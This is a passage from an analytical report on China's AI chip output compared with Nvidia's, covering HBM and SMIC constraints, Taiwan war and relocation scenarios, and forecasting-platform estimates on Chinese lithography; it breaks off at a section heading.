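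These estimates depend on many assumptions about wafers, yields and future chips. But even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei could with Chinese HBM.

### CXMT's late start

CXMT has been slower to make HBM than its plans suggested. In January 2026 its HBM was still in early verification, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 during 2026. SK hynix has sold that generation for years. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) said limited production of the newer HBM3E would start within two months. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* says CXMT is already producing small quantities.

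CXMT's yield is 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, according to Reuters' sources. One source said the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E and would cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT is going ahead anyway because Chinese chip designers are so short of memory. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50%.

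According to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was making HBM in volume at the end of November. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who had made it. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 therefore looks high, unless Huawei's unnamed supplier is Chinese. Excluding all 240,000 would lower Huawei's output from about 3.8% of Nvidia's to 3.3%.

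The table gives SemiAnalysis's estimates of capacity in thousands of wafers a month. The memory figures come from *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), and the SMIC figures come from Patel and colleagues.

| End of year | CXMT, all DRAM | CXMT, HBM only | SMIC, 7 nm and below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265 | 5 | 45 |
| 2026 | 350 | 30 | 60 |
| 2027 | 420 | 55 | 80 |
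| 2028 | 500 | 100 | No estimate |

CXMT could switch to HBM faster, since it has plenty of wafers. But the worldwide shortage has made ordinary DRAM more profitable than HBM, and CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026. Wang and colleagues still expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM. Yield matters as much as the number of wafers, because raising it from 25% to 50% would double CXMT's output from the same number of wafers.

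### SMIC's yields and its attempts at 5 nm

SMIC's yields at 7 nm are poor, but nobody outside the company knows the exact figures. Huawei's 910C has two processor dies of about 665 mm² each, while its Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller so that a larger share of them would work.

If SMIC gets a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip, as Epoch AI assumes in an illustration, the yield formula implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, the yield would be 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 950's smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would supply more than three times as many good dies for the 950 as for the 910C.

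At a 35% yield, a wafer would have about 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips. A third of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026, or 20,000 wafers a month, could then supply processors for about 6 million chips a year, four times as many as Huawei is likely to finish. Even if the real yield were half as high, Huawei would run out of memory before it ran out of processors.

Packaging also seems a less urgent problem than memory. Epoch AI considers it a relative strength for China, whose packaging companies have decades of experience. But Huawei's later chips will put more silicon in each package, and a faulty package wastes everything inside it.

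SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's 3 nm process, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. People have called N+3 both a 7 nm and a 5 nm process, so density is a better guide than the name. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be about 20% denser, which would bring it close to the 5 nm process that TSMC introduced in 2020. Huawei's first AI chip made with N+4 will probably be the Ascend 970, due in late 2028.

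Without EUV, SMIC is unlikely to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm before 2030. A forecast that "China will make 5 nm AI chips by 2028" could therefore come true while China was still eight years behind TSMC.

### Huawei's plans to 2031

Huawei presented the Ascend 960 in September and will start selling it in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). It should be the first Huawei chip to beat Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024. Huawei aims to double performance with the 960 and again with the 970, mainly by putting more or larger dies in each package. The 970 would then come close to Nvidia's B200, four years after that chip came out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

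Even if China's chips stay the same number of years behind Nvidia's, the performance gap can grow because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, up from about 7 times now.

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The company says its first phone chip made this way has 54% more transistors per unit of area and uses 41% less power. By 2031, Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by stacking 5 nm-class layers.

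AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter. At the defect rate in the yield example, about half of two-layer phone chips would have two good layers, compared with fewer than 2% of two-layer AI chips with 800 mm² dies. Huawei therefore plans to practise stacking on phone chips until 2030, when its first stacked Ascend is due. In 2028, Nvidia will reportedly stack dies made on a 1.6 nm process.

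### A second estimate, with more generous assumptions

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, reached similar conclusions in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. These estimates were meant to be generous, but Huawei would still produce only 5%, 4% and 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in those years. With half as many chips, it would produce under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

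Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both estimate that Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, so the assumption for that year was less generous than it looked. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is midway between McGuire's two cases. McGuire wants to keep the export controls, and low Chinese output supports that position, but Epoch AI's more detailed model gives a similar result.

Both estimates compare only Huawei and Nvidia. Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's production of AI computing power, so the national total for 2026 is probably around 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The allied total also includes chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. China is therefore making less than 5% of the world's new AI computing power.

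### The H200s that stayed in Hong Kong

China can also import chips, and early in 2026 the researcher Erich Grunewald expected imports to provide most of its new computing power. Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% of that computing power would come from legally imported H200s, about 25% from Huawei chips made in China, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascend chips that companies had illegally made abroad for Huawei. A B300 does a little over twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H200, so the forecast implied very roughly 450,000 legally imported H200s.

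Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each company could buy up to 100,000, the Chinese news site Phoenix (2026) reported. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that Nvidia had shipped the first of them by August but still expected no data-centre revenue from China in the following quarter. Sales to China in that quarter came to $2.4 billion, or about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue.

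On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She didn't explain why, but Beijing had been holding up imports. AsiaOne reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, Nvidia's sales to China since the spring would come to at most about 130,000 H200s, less than a third of what Grunewald's forecast implied.

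Grunewald may have underestimated Chinese production. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is equivalent to roughly 380,000 B300s, over four times what Grunewald allowed for Huawei chips made in China. The comparison is loose, partly because Epoch AI's estimate includes chips with TSMC processors. The total for 2026 could still fall within Grunewald's interval, with far more Huawei chips and far fewer imports than expected.

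The H200s in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make this year. Beijing is keeping them out, giving up that computing power now to protect the market for Chinese chips. McGuire thought Beijing had earlier refused a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, almost certainly as a negotiating tactic to get better ones. Washington then offered the much better H200, and Beijing kept most of those out too.

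### Why some analysts see China as nearly self-sufficient

Other analysts measure China's progress by market share and revenue, and their figures are very different. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, says the two companies are set to dominate China's AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a similar forecast. The brokerage Bernstein ranks Huawei first in the Chinese market and thinks domestic supply could exceed demand by 2028.

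These forecasts and Epoch AI can both be right. If Chinese customers bought all of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and only 98,000 from abroad, Huawei would have 90% of the Chinese market but still make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Its market share would also rise if Beijing blocked more imports, even if Huawei made no more chips.

Revenue can be similarly misleading. When Huawei and Cambricon raise prices because memory is scarce, they can earn more without supplying more computing power.

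"Demand" is the least clear part of Bernstein's forecast. It normally means what customers are likely to buy, which depends on their budgets and what is for sale. According to McGuire, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones in late 2025. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get enough chips. If so, supply could catch up with Chinese companies' planned purchases by 2028 and still leave them with far less computing power than they want.

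There was no sign of a surplus in late 2026. Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as its chip supply tightened (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Bernstein's date is possible if CXMT's output grows quickly, but it would mark the end of China's shortage, not parity with Nvidia.

### How much is enough?

RAND's standard for independence, which is to meet all of China's advanced AI needs, depends on what those needs are.

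**Military use.** China's armed forces probably need the fewest chips. Drones and missiles mostly use small processors, many of which China can make at older nodes. Beijing could also give the military first choice of Huawei's larger chips. A tenth of Huawei's output in 2026 would be 88,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run many copies of a trained model. The military would need far more only if its advantage depended on having a better model than anyone else.

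Running a model for hundreds of millions of people takes many chips. Huawei does somewhat better here because of its chips' bandwidth. Measured by bandwidth, its output with Chinese HBM would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, according to Epoch AI. China could probably run useful services for its own population with these chips, but it would have to ration the most demanding services.

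Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. Grunewald cites an estimate that a cluster Oracle runs for ByteDance in Southeast Asia could reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. That is around two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year, so the American licensing rule of November 2026 could deprive China of a lot of computing power if Washington refuses the licences.

Volume matters most for training frontier models. The largest AI data centre operating when McGuire wrote had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. On paper, Huawei's entire 2026 output could fill three data centres of that size. Beijing could therefore support one or two very large training projects if it gave them most of the country's new chips, but that would leave little for other Chinese developers.

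China will find it harder to keep up after that. The computing power used for a leading training run has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. If the largest data centres grew that fast, they would need about 20 million H100-equivalents by late 2028, about 20 times what Huawei could make that year with Chinese HBM. Data centres will probably grow more slowly, because developers can train for longer. Better algorithms can also make up for some of the missing chips, so Chinese models need not be as far behind as Chinese hardware.

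China could sell AI chips to buyers the allies refused only if it had chips to spare. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt. But McGuire estimates that the 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips the US planned to let the United Arab Emirates buy in 2025 had half as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. At the volumes likely before 2030, China could supply a few favoured governments, but not most of the countries that now depend on Nvidia.

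## How war over Taiwan or relocation to America could change who makes the chips

Nvidia's lead over Huawei depends on factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and has never ruled out taking by force. A war could stop those factories within days, but most forecasts of chip production assume that they will keep running and that countries' shares will change slowly. Production could also move more gradually to the United States, where TSMC is building a second centre of advanced chipmaking in Arizona.

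### How much Taiwan makes

Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Its share is smaller if older chips count as advanced. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites older TrendForce estimates that Taiwan had 68% of world capacity at 16 nm and below, and 80% of the capacity that uses EUV. The 90% figure is the best guide to Taiwan's share of AI chips, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors.

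TSMC is still mostly in Taiwan, despite the news about its foreign factories. More than 90% of its capacity and 87% of its employees are there, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*. It began volume production on its 2 nm process in late 2025 at two Taiwanese sites, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung.

Some chips made elsewhere also pass through Taiwan. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Until American packaging plants open, most AI processors made in Arizona have to cross the Pacific for packaging before anyone can use them. South Korean memory depends on Taiwan too, since TSMC makes the bottom layer of SK hynix's newest HBM stacks.

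### Could China run captured fabs?

If Chinese forces captured TSMC's fabs undamaged, they would have the EUV machines that China has been unable to buy since 2019. ASML may be able to disable these machines remotely. *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a 2024 Bloomberg report carried by the Bangkok Post, cites anonymous sources who said ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could do so. TechCentral adds that ASML could use the connection through which it services and updates the machines. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

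The reports describe this as a shutdown, though some headlines called it a "self-destruct". No outsider knows whether the command would get through if China had already cut Taiwan's communications, or whether Chinese engineers could eventually undo the shutdown. This may not matter much, because EUV machines need a large team of technicians and a supply of ASML's parts to keep working. According to Evertiq's *ASML*, those specialists are unlikely to stay through an invasion.

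The reported shutdown covers only EUV machines, so it would not stop older lines. TSMC's original 7 nm process uses only immersion DUV, and 7 nm chips still brought in 11% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). SMIC's engineers know similar machines well, and YMTC has kept its fabs running without American servicing since 2022. China could plausibly restart a captured 7 nm line, though with lower yields and only if it could replace the Japanese photoresist. It would need ASML's help to restart lines at 5 nm and below.

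If China occupied Taiwan, most of TSMC's engineers would still be there. The company has about 72,000 staff in Taiwan, and few of them could leave once the ports and airports closed. An occupying government could order them back to work, but production would depend on them tuning hundreds of steps and reporting faults honestly. A resentful engineer could ruin wafers in ways that a manager from the mainland might never trace.

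Losing design customers would hurt China less. Nvidia, Apple and AMD would stop ordering, but Huawei has plenty of its own designs, including a phone chip that TSMC made for it at 5 nm in 2020. Huawei's output is limited more by memory than by processors, so Micron's HBM plants in Taiwan might be worth more to Huawei than TSMC's fabs.

Even EUV machines that never ran again would be useful to China, because each contains a full set of Zeiss mirrors, the hardest part for China's own programme to make. Engineers could measure the mirrors or try to fit them into a Chinese prototype. They would not learn how to polish new ones this way, but it could shorten the programme, which has so far relied on parts from older machines.

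The fabs are most likely to survive if Taiwan accepts Beijing's rule without a battle. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, interviewed for the Hoover Institution's *Taiwan* (2026), describes a Chinese strategy of unification "without firing a shot", through military pressure, psychological warfare and efforts to divide Taiwan politically. Beijing could then control working fabs with their staff in place. ASML and the Japanese chemical companies could stop those fabs by withholding supplies, but Nvidia would have nowhere else to get most of its processors. Because each side could badly damage the other, they might well agree to keep trading.

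### What would remain if Taiwan's fabs stopped

A blockade could stop chip production in Taiwan without damaging any fabs, because the island imports nearly all its fuel. Gas generates close to half of Taiwan's electricity, and its gas storage tanks hold less than two weeks' supply. Fabs are also slow to recover from power cuts. In 2019 a 13-minute cut at a flash-memory complex in Yokkaichi, Japan, disrupted production for about a month. TSMC could probably restart most of its lines within months of a short blockade, whereas replacing destroyed fabs would take years.

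Without Taiwan's plants, the remaining producers would be TSMC in Arizona and Japan, Samsung in South Korea and Texas, and Intel in Arizona, Oregon and Ireland. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute projects that Taiwan will have 61% of world capacity between 2 and 6 nm in 2029. Of the remaining capacity, the United States would have the most, followed by South Korea and Japan. Those three countries and Europe would together have 38 times China's capacity in that range.

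That comparison makes the allies' position look easier than it would be. Each chip is designed for one company's manufacturing process, so Nvidia could not simply send its files to Samsung. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that changing foundries takes about five years. Wei has good reason to discourage customers from leaving, and engineers would skip some steps in an emergency, but even two years would be a long time without new chips. Samsung would be a better fallback than it was a few years ago. Zeng reports that yields are gradually improving on its 2 nm process, which Samsung now uses to make a phone processor and chips for cryptocurrency mining.

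Arizona could help sooner because it already runs the 4 nm-class process that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use. The plant is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). At 1 cm² each, those chips would use about as much silicon as the processor dies in the 5.9 million chips Nvidia will produce in 2026, which have two 8 cm² dies each. Large dies lose more to defects, and some of Apple's chips are probably smaller than 1 cm², so the plant could not fully replace Nvidia's supply. But it could make a substantial part of it if Washington persuaded Apple to wait for its chips.

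Packaging would then be the worst shortage. In July, with every Taiwanese plant working, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's rival packaging method, EMIB-T. Intel and the independent packaging companies could expand, but from a small base in AI chips. Memory would also be scarce, because Micron would have lost its Taiwanese plants and SK hynix would need another company to make the base layer of its memory.

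If war cut off Taiwan's chips, China's smaller supply chain probably wouldn't lead for long, if at all. If factories outside Taiwan could replace only a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would still make 2.3 million H100-equivalents, about twice what all of China is making this year. If packaging failed completely, China could lead in new production for a year or so, but the United States would still have far more chips running in its data centres. China's output would probably fall too, because its fabs still buy Japanese chemicals and foreign spare parts, and the allies would have little reason to keep selling them during a war.

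### Moving production to Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. By July 2026 it was contributing to profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC planned to move equipment into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026, and that fab should begin volume production of 3 nm chips in the second half of 2027. TSMC planned to move equipment into the third fab in September 2027.

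TSMC has announced far more investment in Arizona than it has started building. In July it added $100 billion to its plans there, for a total of $265 billion, without a firm schedule. It broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December but has given no production date for it, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). At the ceremony President Trump put the total at $365 billion, but no factories have yet been tied to the additional $100 billion. Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026) reports that TSMC confirmed only $265 billion, whereas EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) says Wei announced the extra money in person.

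Forecasts of the American share differ widely, mainly because they count different things. TrendForce reports estimates from Taiwan's economy ministry, while SemiMedia cites a much higher estimate from TrendForce itself. Lien Hsien-ming, a Taiwanese economist, gives a low figure in Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports Wei's figure in *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*.

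| Forecaster | What it counts | American share | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lien Hsien-ming | TSMC's advanced processes | Under 15% | End of Trump's term |
| Taiwan's economy ministry | Production below 5 nm | 15%, then 20% | 2030, then 2036 |
| TrendForce | World capacity at advanced nodes | 28% | 2030 |
| C.C. Wei | TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below | About 30% | "After completion" |

The ministry gives Taiwan the other 85% in 2030 and 80% in 2036, which leaves nothing for South Korea, so it is probably counting only TSMC. TrendForce's 28% presumably includes Intel, which makes its most advanced processors in Chandler, Arizona, and Samsung, which has a 2 nm project in Taylor, Texas. The figures from Lien, Wei and the ministry predate the July expansion. But TSMC is also building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, and Wei says a new process now takes five to seven years to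 develop and bring to full production. Most of the new investment in America would therefore affect shares after 2030.

In January 2026, U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set a goal of bringing 40% of Taiwan's whole chip supply chain to the United States and threatened 100% tariffs otherwise, according to Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026). Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called this "impossible" and said the most advanced technology would stay in Taiwan, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported. The Stimson Center describes a different goal of meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic plants by the end of Trump's term. The United States could reach this second goal while Taiwan kept most of the world's production.

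The U.S. and Taiwanese governments signed a deal in January. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* lists at least $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion in credit guarantees. But Focus Taiwan reports that the memorandum sets no timeline for the investment and lets the companies decide the pace.

American tariff rules also let much of the production stay in Taiwan. A company that has finished an American plant may import one and a half times that plant's capacity without paying the chip tariff. If it sold all its American output in America, up to 60% of its sales there could still be duty-free imports from Taiwan.

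### Could the United States make the chips alone?

Even with more fabs in Arizona, the United States would still need EUV machines from the Netherlands with German optics, photoresist from Japan and most of its HBM from South Korea. ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego, but they use German lasers, and no American company makes a whole lithography machine.

Memory looks more achievable, since Micron already makes HBM and is building memory fabs in Idaho. Chemicals and wafers are in between, because foreign suppliers have followed their customers to America. Taiwan's GlobalWafers makes wafers in Texas, and Japan's JSR owns a company in Oregon that makes EUV photoresist. In an emergency, Washington could seize or direct these plants, though they would still need imported ingredients and know-how.

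If the allies ever cut the United States off, the EUV machines it already had would only delay the effects. An American monopoly would also require the other producers to stop, but Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC are all expanding at home.

### Does Taiwan's importance protect it?

Many people in Taiwan think the chip industry protects the island, and call it a "silicon shield". They argue that China buys so many Taiwanese chips that an attack would wreck its own electronics industry, and that the United States needs them so much that it would have to help defend the island. On this view, Cheng's refusal to move 40% of production makes sense, because every fab that leaves gives Washington a little less reason to defend Taiwan.

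Export controls have weakened the first part of the argument. China can no longer buy TSMC's best AI chips freely, so it would lose less if the fabs stopped. It would lose even less if Chinese fabs made more of the older chips that it still buys from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* suggests that depriving the United States of chips could itself be a motive for an attack, even if China could never run the fabs.

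Glaser doubts that chips matter much either way, and argues that interest in TSMC does not drive Beijing's decisions. If Beijing cares about Taiwan mainly for reasons of sovereignty and national pride, the fabs give it no reason to invade and little reason to hold back. This is also a problem for a 2021 proposal by two scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, to deter an invasion with a credible threat to destroy TSMC's fabs. The threat would work only if Beijing put a high value on keeping them.

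The second part of the shield is harder to dismiss because it concerns American rather than Chinese motives. Even by the ministry's estimates, the United States would get most of its advanced chips from Taiwan well into the 2030s. But the peace so far doesn't show whether the shield works, because an invasion would be extremely difficult and costly even if Taiwan made no chips.

### How likely is a war?

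For years American officials focused on 2027 because they believed Xi Jinping had told his military to be ready to take Taiwan by then, though being ready did not mean planning to attack. In March 2026 US intelligence agencies judged that China did not then plan to invade in 2027 and preferred to gain control of the island without force.

By October, US officials saw an invasion before 2028 as "increasingly unlikely", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They gave two main reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has delayed military preparations and left only two active members on the formerly seven-member commission that runs the armed forces. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election brings in a friendlier government. If the current president, Lai Ching-te, wins again, one official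 expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty". *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) also argues that many observers overstate the likelihood of war and that the 2027 countdown causes needless panic.

None of these officials gave a percentage. In formal American intelligence reports, "unlikely" means a 20 to 45% chance and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, but officials talking anonymously to a reporter may have meant something much lower. They were also talking about an invasion. A blockade, or a coastguard "quarantine" that stopped selected ships, would need fewer troops, could start with less warning, and could stop the fabs just as effectively.

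The reassurance also covers only the next year or so. A forecast for 2035 has to account for at least two more Taiwanese presidential terms and whatever the Chinese military has learned by then. If, for illustration, the chance of a war or blockade were 2% a year, it would be about 17% over the nine years from 2027 to 2035, which is high enough to include in the forecast.

### What each case would do to the supply chain

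The table applies the self-sufficiency test to chips at 5 nm and below. It assumes that China has not yet built its own complete chain when the event happens.

| Case | Does China gain a complete chain? | What the other countries keep |
|---|---|---|
| China captures the fabs and suppliers cut it off | No, for lack of EUV service and parts | Every step, but with far fewer fabs and a severe packaging shortage |
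| Taiwan accepts Beijing's rule and trade continues | No, but China gains a chokepoint of its own | Machines, materials and most HBM |
| War destroys the fabs | No | The same as after a capture |
| A blockade stops them for some months | No | The same, until the fabs restart |
| Production moves to the United States | No | Every step, with more of it under American control |

Neither war over Taiwan nor relocation to America would give one country a complete supply chain for AI chips. Capturing, blockading or bombarding Taiwan would only remove a producer, and for the first year or so the world might have no complete chain for making the chips at volume, because so much packaging capacity would be lost. Relocation would not remove any producers, and it would make America's allies better able to survive the loss of Taiwan but more dependent on Washington.

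The effect of a war over Taiwan would depend heavily on when it happened. In 2028 Arizona should be making 3 nm chips, and TSMC's second plant in Kumamoto, Japan, is due to start making them that year, according to Focus Taiwan. China would probably still depend on imported lithography machines. By 2035 the allies would have more fabs outside Taiwan, but China might have a complete 7 nm supply chain that a war in the strait would not necessarily damage. Losing Taiwan then would leave both supply chains working, but the allied one would be much closer in size to China's. China would become the sole producer only if the fighting also shut down South Korean, Japanese and American fabs for years.

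## How to put probabilities on the outcomes

Few public forecasts give probabilities for who will make advanced AI chips in the 2030s. Most of those that do cover only Chinese lithography, and they seem to differ widely.

The Metaculus question *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* has the most optimistic forecast for China. Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probabilities, which they can revise at any time, into one figure. In early June 2026, 51 forecasters gave an 87% chance that a Chinese fab would be using EUV in volume production before 2033. Forecasts that start from ASML's history put Chinese EUV production in the late 2030s or later. Both can be right because they describe different events, but the difference in wording explains only part of the gap.

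### The forecasts so far

Between 22 October and 30 November 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd made forecasts on two lithography questions, *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) and *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024). "ArFi" means immersion DUV. The table shows the final forecasts for both questions beside the main ones from Metaculus.

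| Platform | What has to happen | Deadline | Forecast | Date and forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A Chinese fab has a volume production process that uses EUV | Before 2033 | 87% | June 2026, 51 |
| Metaculus | A Chinese firm markets an EUV machine | Before 2033 | 90% | June 2026, 55 |
| Metaculus | China manufactures EUV equipment domestically | None | Median of May 2027 | June 2026, 33 |
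| Metaculus | A Chinese fab reaches volume production at 3 nm or below | Before 2030 | 75% | June 2026, 49 |
| Metaculus | A fab anywhere uses a Chinese-made immersion DUV machine in volume production | Before 2028 | 80% | September 2025, 25 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | A Chinese organisation produces EUV machines capable of at least 90 wafers an hour | Before 2030 | 45% | November 2024 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | A Chinese organisation produces immersion DUV machines capable of at least 140 wafers an hour | Before 2026 | 37% | November 2024 |

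RAND's crowd gave EUV, the harder machine, a better chance than DUV because China had five years to build it, compared with thirteen months for DUV. On 5 November the forecasts were only 25% for DUV and 32% for EUV, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024). They rose 12 or 13 points in under four weeks, so the final figures are a rough guide at best.

The main Metaculus figure has been steadier. It was 80% in autumn 2024 and 90% a year later, then slipped to 87%. Over the period of that slip, the forecast on a related question by a Metaculus user, *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023), rose from 80% in September 2025 to 90% the following June. So in 2025 the site's forecasters thought a Chinese fab was more likely to use EUV in volume than a Chinese firm was to put an EUV machine on the market.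 That would make sense if some of them expected the fab to use foreign machines, or expected Huawei to build machines for its partners without offering them for sale. But different people answer each question, and the groups are small, so a ten-point gap may mean nothing.

None of these questions covers a complete chain. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) explained that crowds are good at forecasting specific events in the near future but struggle with the broad questions that matter to governments. CSET, which ran the platform that later became RAND's, tried to solve this by breaking scenarios for US–China relations into measurable quantities, such as the level of trade. This makes each forecast easier to check, but someone still has to decide how the forecasts fit together.

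Broad wording can also hide a contradiction. In one scenario on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site, called "China indigenizes chip production", Beijing subsidised purchases of more foreign chipmaking equipment, which would fail the self-sufficiency test. In 2021 CSET asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry. AI Futures Project considers that question too vague, since an industry can be competitive in older machines without making any EUV machines.

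### An expert panel and a crowd

RAND also wanted to know whether experts would do better than its crowd, so its *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (May 2026) compares crowd forecasting with the Delphi method. In a typical Delphi exercise, experts give their estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This makes it harder for the most senior or talkative person to decide the group's answer.

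Both groups forecast whether China could produce advanced lithography machines by 2026 and by 2030. They based their forecasts on similar factors, and the experts were slightly more accurate, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a digest of think-tank research. The experts put more weight on how little time China had. RAND recommended that researchers keep collecting data and train their forecasters.

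The result is weak evidence that experts are better forecasters. When RAND published it, only the 2026 deadline had passed, so each group had only one forecast that could be scored. If the answer was no, the more accurate group was the one that had given the lower probability. The experts might have given a lower one because they knew more about lithography, revised their estimates together, or were more cautious.

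A third way to choose forecasters is by their past results. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) reports that a group of 50 "Pro" forecasters with strong records consistently beat the wider crowd in 2024. That comparison covered many questions on many subjects, so it is better evidence than one workshop, but it doesn't show how well the same people would do on lithography.

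### Reading the fine print

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a question ends as yes or no. RAND's criteria for both machines require the producer to be based in China and exclude machines built only for research, prototype development or demonstration. The speed thresholds are about half what ASML's best machines could reach in 2024. These rules are strict about the machine but leave out most of what a fab needs. A machine could meet them with German lenses inside, without reaching any minimum yield, and before any customer had sold a chip made on it.

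The main Metaculus question is about the fab, and its title doesn't specify who must build the machine. On a plain reading, a Chinese fab with an imported or smuggled ASML machine would count. This matters in practice because in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026, *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*).

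One EUV machine might be enough for what people would call volume production. Suppose it exposed 150 wafers an hour and ran 70% of the time, and each wafer needed 14 EUV exposures. It could then process about 5,400 wafers a month, or roughly 9% of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity at the end of 2026. It probably couldn't keep that up for long without ASML's engineers and parts. But if it did, a forecaster who had said "no" because China couldn't build an EUV machine would be wrong.

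"Chinese fab" is also ambiguous. It could include SK hynix's plant in Wuxi, or TSMC's plants if Taiwan came under Beijing's rule. A careful question writer would specify whether ownership or location makes a fab Chinese.

Node names also make forecasting questions ambiguous. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab achieve volume production* (2023) covers 5, 3 and 2 nm, and forecasters gave the 3 nm version a 75% chance in June 2026. SMIC is unlikely to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm by 2030 without EUV, so either those forecasters expect EUV very soon or they expect SMIC to call a less advanced process "3 nm". A question that set a minimum number of transistors per square millimetre would be less ambiguous.

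### How much of the disagreement is about words

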